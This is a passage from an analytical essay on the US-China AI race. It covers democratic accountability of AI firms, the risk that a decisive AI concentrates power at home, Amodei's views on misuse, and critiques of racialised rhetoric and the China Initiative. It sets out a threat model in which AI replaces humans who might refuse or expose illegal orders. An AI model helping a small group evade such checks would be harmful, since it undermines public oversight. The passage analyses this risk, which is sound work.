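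People in other countries have even less control over American AI. A Kenyan business owner who depends on an American model cannot vote for the politicians who regulate it. AI Now Institute's *China in Global Tech Discourse* criticizes talk of a "values war" between two powers for implying that the rest of the world has no values of its own. Phenomenal World adds that poorer countries mostly lease American or Chinese systems without learning to build their own.

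A company in a democracy faces limits that a Chinese one does not. Journalists can investigate it, customers can sue it, and it can take its own government to court. Its employees can also protest, as Google's did in 2018 over a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. These checks are a real advantage of democracy, but they can weaken. Google's management withdrew the promise seven years later, and voters had no say in the decision. So the critics are right that an American company's lead is not automatically democratic, though it would be harder to make a Chinese company's lead democratic.

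### Who would control a decisive system at home?

Mateusz argues in the LessWrong essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that if one country won the race, AI powerful enough to dominate the world might leave power with a small "ruling class", such as the US government and the companies that built the system. That much power might corrupt its holders and so destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

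The case for racing assumes that an AI system could be strong enough for one country to overpower every other. A system that strong would probably also let the people who command it overpower everyone else in their own country. An AI system that does the work of soldiers, police and officials could help a president run a police force or silence a newspaper, which nuclear weapons can't do.

The mechanism is the same one Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear in dictatorships, where AI would replace people who might refuse orders. Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only five people are needed, that chance rises to 95 percent. Real people influence each other, so the true numbers would differ, but an order that needs fewer people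 is easier to keep secret in any country.

Aschenbrenner replies that democracies are worth defending because they let people notice and correct mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, as long as American institutions survive it. They might not if a handful of officials and executives no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Mateusz complains that supporters of racing usually just assume that American dominance would be good. When someone asks whom it would be good for, they tend to cite "Western" or "democratic" values without saying who would be in charge.

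Mateusz describes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. The danger is also much smaller if AI gives its owner only an ordinary advantage, or if several companies have systems of similar strength. Competition between American labs gives them a reason to cut corners on safety, but it also makes it harder for any one of them to seize power. A single national project would remove that protection by putting the most powerful system under one chain of command. Anyone who proposes a Manhattan Project for AGI therefore needs to explain who could refuse its director's orders.

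Racing can also encourage a democracy to copy its rival's worst tools. The Intercept (2019) asked why Americans should mind falling behind China in technology for social control, and concluded that "second place sounds more than fine". This is right about systems for tracking dissidents but less convincing about AI in general, because software that recognizes faces is similar to software that recognizes tanks, and an army may need the latter.

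### Developers who name themselves as a danger

Amodei discusses the danger of concentrated power at home in *The Adolescence of Technology*, although some critics imply that AI companies never do. He ranks those who might misuse AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He writes that companies could, for example, use their products to brainwash enormous numbers of users.

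He compares a democracy's AI weapons to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but with great care, because he fears that a few people with "fingers on the button" could command a drone army on their own.

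Amodei also doubts that existing American law is enough. He thinks the Constitution would probably let the government record conversations in public places on a huge scale. Until now the recordings would have been of limited use because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was disloyal. He would support a new civil liberties law, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

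Amodei also discusses private wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI could create fortunes in the trillions. He says that AI companies' financial interests and the government's political interests are already so closely tied that companies hesitate to criticise the government. AI Now says something similar about the industry.

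Quartz reads the essay partly as a "positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company openly worried about an AI gold rush that it is helping to lead. That may be true, but the essay answers the criticism that AI developers see danger only in other countries, and it gives outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to.

Amodei's remedies are tougher on China than on AI companies, though. He wants a complete ban on selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China, which he calls perhaps the most important single action available. He says ordinary corporate governance is probably not enough for AI companies, but he mostly suggests that the public watch them carefully and that they promise not to do certain things, such as stockpile military hardware. The law he proposed later in 2026 is stricter, but it would do more to stop companies from building dangerous models than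 to stop a president from misusing safe ones.

Amodei's proposals also conflict in their timing. He wants democracies to reach self-improving AI first, possibly within a few years, and he wants new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to limit what they do with it. The last time Congress proposed an amendment that the states ratified was in 1971. If the technology arrives before the limits, the people in charge of it will have to agree to restrain themselves. Amodei's reply doesn't resolve this criticism, because he agrees about the danger and his timetable makes it harder to prevent.

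### Older fears of Asian technology

Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher on race and technology, asks why China in particular seems so threatening. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), she draws on Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to argue that American talk of an AI arms race repeats older fears that Asia would overrun or control the West. These fears, known in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as the "Yellow Peril", helped bring about laws against Asian immigration in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

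Her first argument is that race talk presents America and China as opposite civilisations. The political scientist Samuel Huntington popularised this idea in 1993 in "The Clash of Civilizations?", where he argued that cultural conflicts are harder to settle than political or economic ones because people can't change what they are. In an earlier essay for AI Now, McInerney finds the same idea in the NSCAI report's claim that the AI competition "is also a values competition". Negotiators can ask Beijing to change a policy, but they would have nothing to negotiate if the problem were Chinese civilisation itself.

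This is a useful warning, but it does not clearly apply to the NSCAI's phrase. The commission was writing about a policy, the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance. Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture, is a democracy, so someone can object to Beijing's values without objecting to Chinese civilisation.

McInerney's second argument concerns "techno-Orientalism", the habit of portraying Asian societies as technologically advanced but morally or culturally deficient. In the podcast episode *Hot Take*, Drage and McInerney trace it to the 1980s, when many Americans feared Japan's industrial success. Films such as *Blade Runner* set bleak futures in Asian-looking cities where people were hard to tell from machines. McInerney connects this to an older stereotype of Asian people as machine-like workers, which survives in descriptions of China as a "human factory".

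The alarm about Japan also helped win money for AI research under Reagan. Ahmed says Japan wanted AI to support a shrinking workforce and care for old people, but that people in the US military and at Stanford presented this, with little evidence, as a plan for military domination.

The comparison supports McInerney's argument because Americans feared Japan's technology even though Japan was a democracy and an American ally. Dictatorship therefore cannot fully explain such fears, but racism need not either. Japan was then the world's second-largest economy and had overtaken American companies in memory chips. Americans also feared Soviet missiles and satellites. A powerful rival can cause alarm wherever it is, and old stereotypes may make the alarm stronger or last longer. McInerney's work shows that the images are similar, but it can't measure how much they add to the alarm.

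### Chinese-American scientists and the China Initiative

The clearest harm to people of Chinese descent came from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to fight economic espionage. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counts 148 individual defendants. Prosecutors accused one of them, MIT professor Gang Chen, of failing to disclose ties to China in research grant applications. A court dismissed all the charges against him in January 2022. Feng (2024) reports that of more than 70 cases, about 90 percent involved people of Chinese ethnicity and only about a quarter led to convictions, usually on much lesser charges.

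McInerney links these prosecutions to race rhetoric and to wider talk of Chinese espionage, but the wider talk probably matters more. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of Economic Espionage Act cases that identified defendants' ethnicity from their names, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. That increase began years before anyone talked about an AI race with China, and Chen's own research is on heat transfer, not AI. Race talk therefore did not start such prosecutions, though it may have helped keep them popular.

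Defenders of the initiative say it followed the evidence. Chu and Hirono quote a House committee that wanted to revive it, which noted that 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. The American Institute of Physics reports that Representative Lance Gooden, asked why so many defendants were of Chinese descent, said that foreign nationals tend to recruit people of their own origin, especially when they work for the Chinese Communist Party.

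If Gooden is right, the 90 percent figure does not prove bias, but ancestry is still a poor reason for suspicion. Suppose 100 of 100,000 scientists of Chinese descent were spying. Even if every Chinese spy came from this group, 99.9 percent of its members would be innocent. The low conviction rate is better evidence against the initiative, since about nine in ten federal defendants normally plead guilty. The rate is low partly because some of the accused were in China, where American courts could not reach them, but that does not explain why prosecutors dropped a case like Chen's, in which the defendant was in Massachusetts.

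Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He said genuine security concerns had motivated the department, but grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias and could scare scientists away from research. He also said the department's target was the Chinese government and its agents, not people of Chinese descent.

McInerney agrees that the distinction matters. She condemns Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs and rejects the conclusion that nobody may criticise China. She is concerned about the point at which political criticism becomes racial. The reply that opposing a government is not the same as hating a people therefore doesn't answer her criticism. It is correct in principle, but American prosecutors did not always keep the two apart, and people who had done nothing wrong suffered as a result.

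The prosecutions may also have hurt the United States in the competition they were meant to help it win. Chen said in 2024 that they had deterred talented people from coming to America. *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires*, a 2025 interview in The Diplomat, says that many Chinese researchers, including some in AI, moved back to China because of the initiative. Neither source gives a number, but even a modest loss would matter in a field where so many researchers were born in China.

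Congress considered reviving the initiative in its 2026 spending bill but dropped the language that January, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026). Lawyers and activists say a new version exists anyway, and *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports their claim that the Trump administration has increased its targeting of Chinese scientists. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, said "China Initiative 2.0" has clearly begun (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). He added that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence is any stronger this time.
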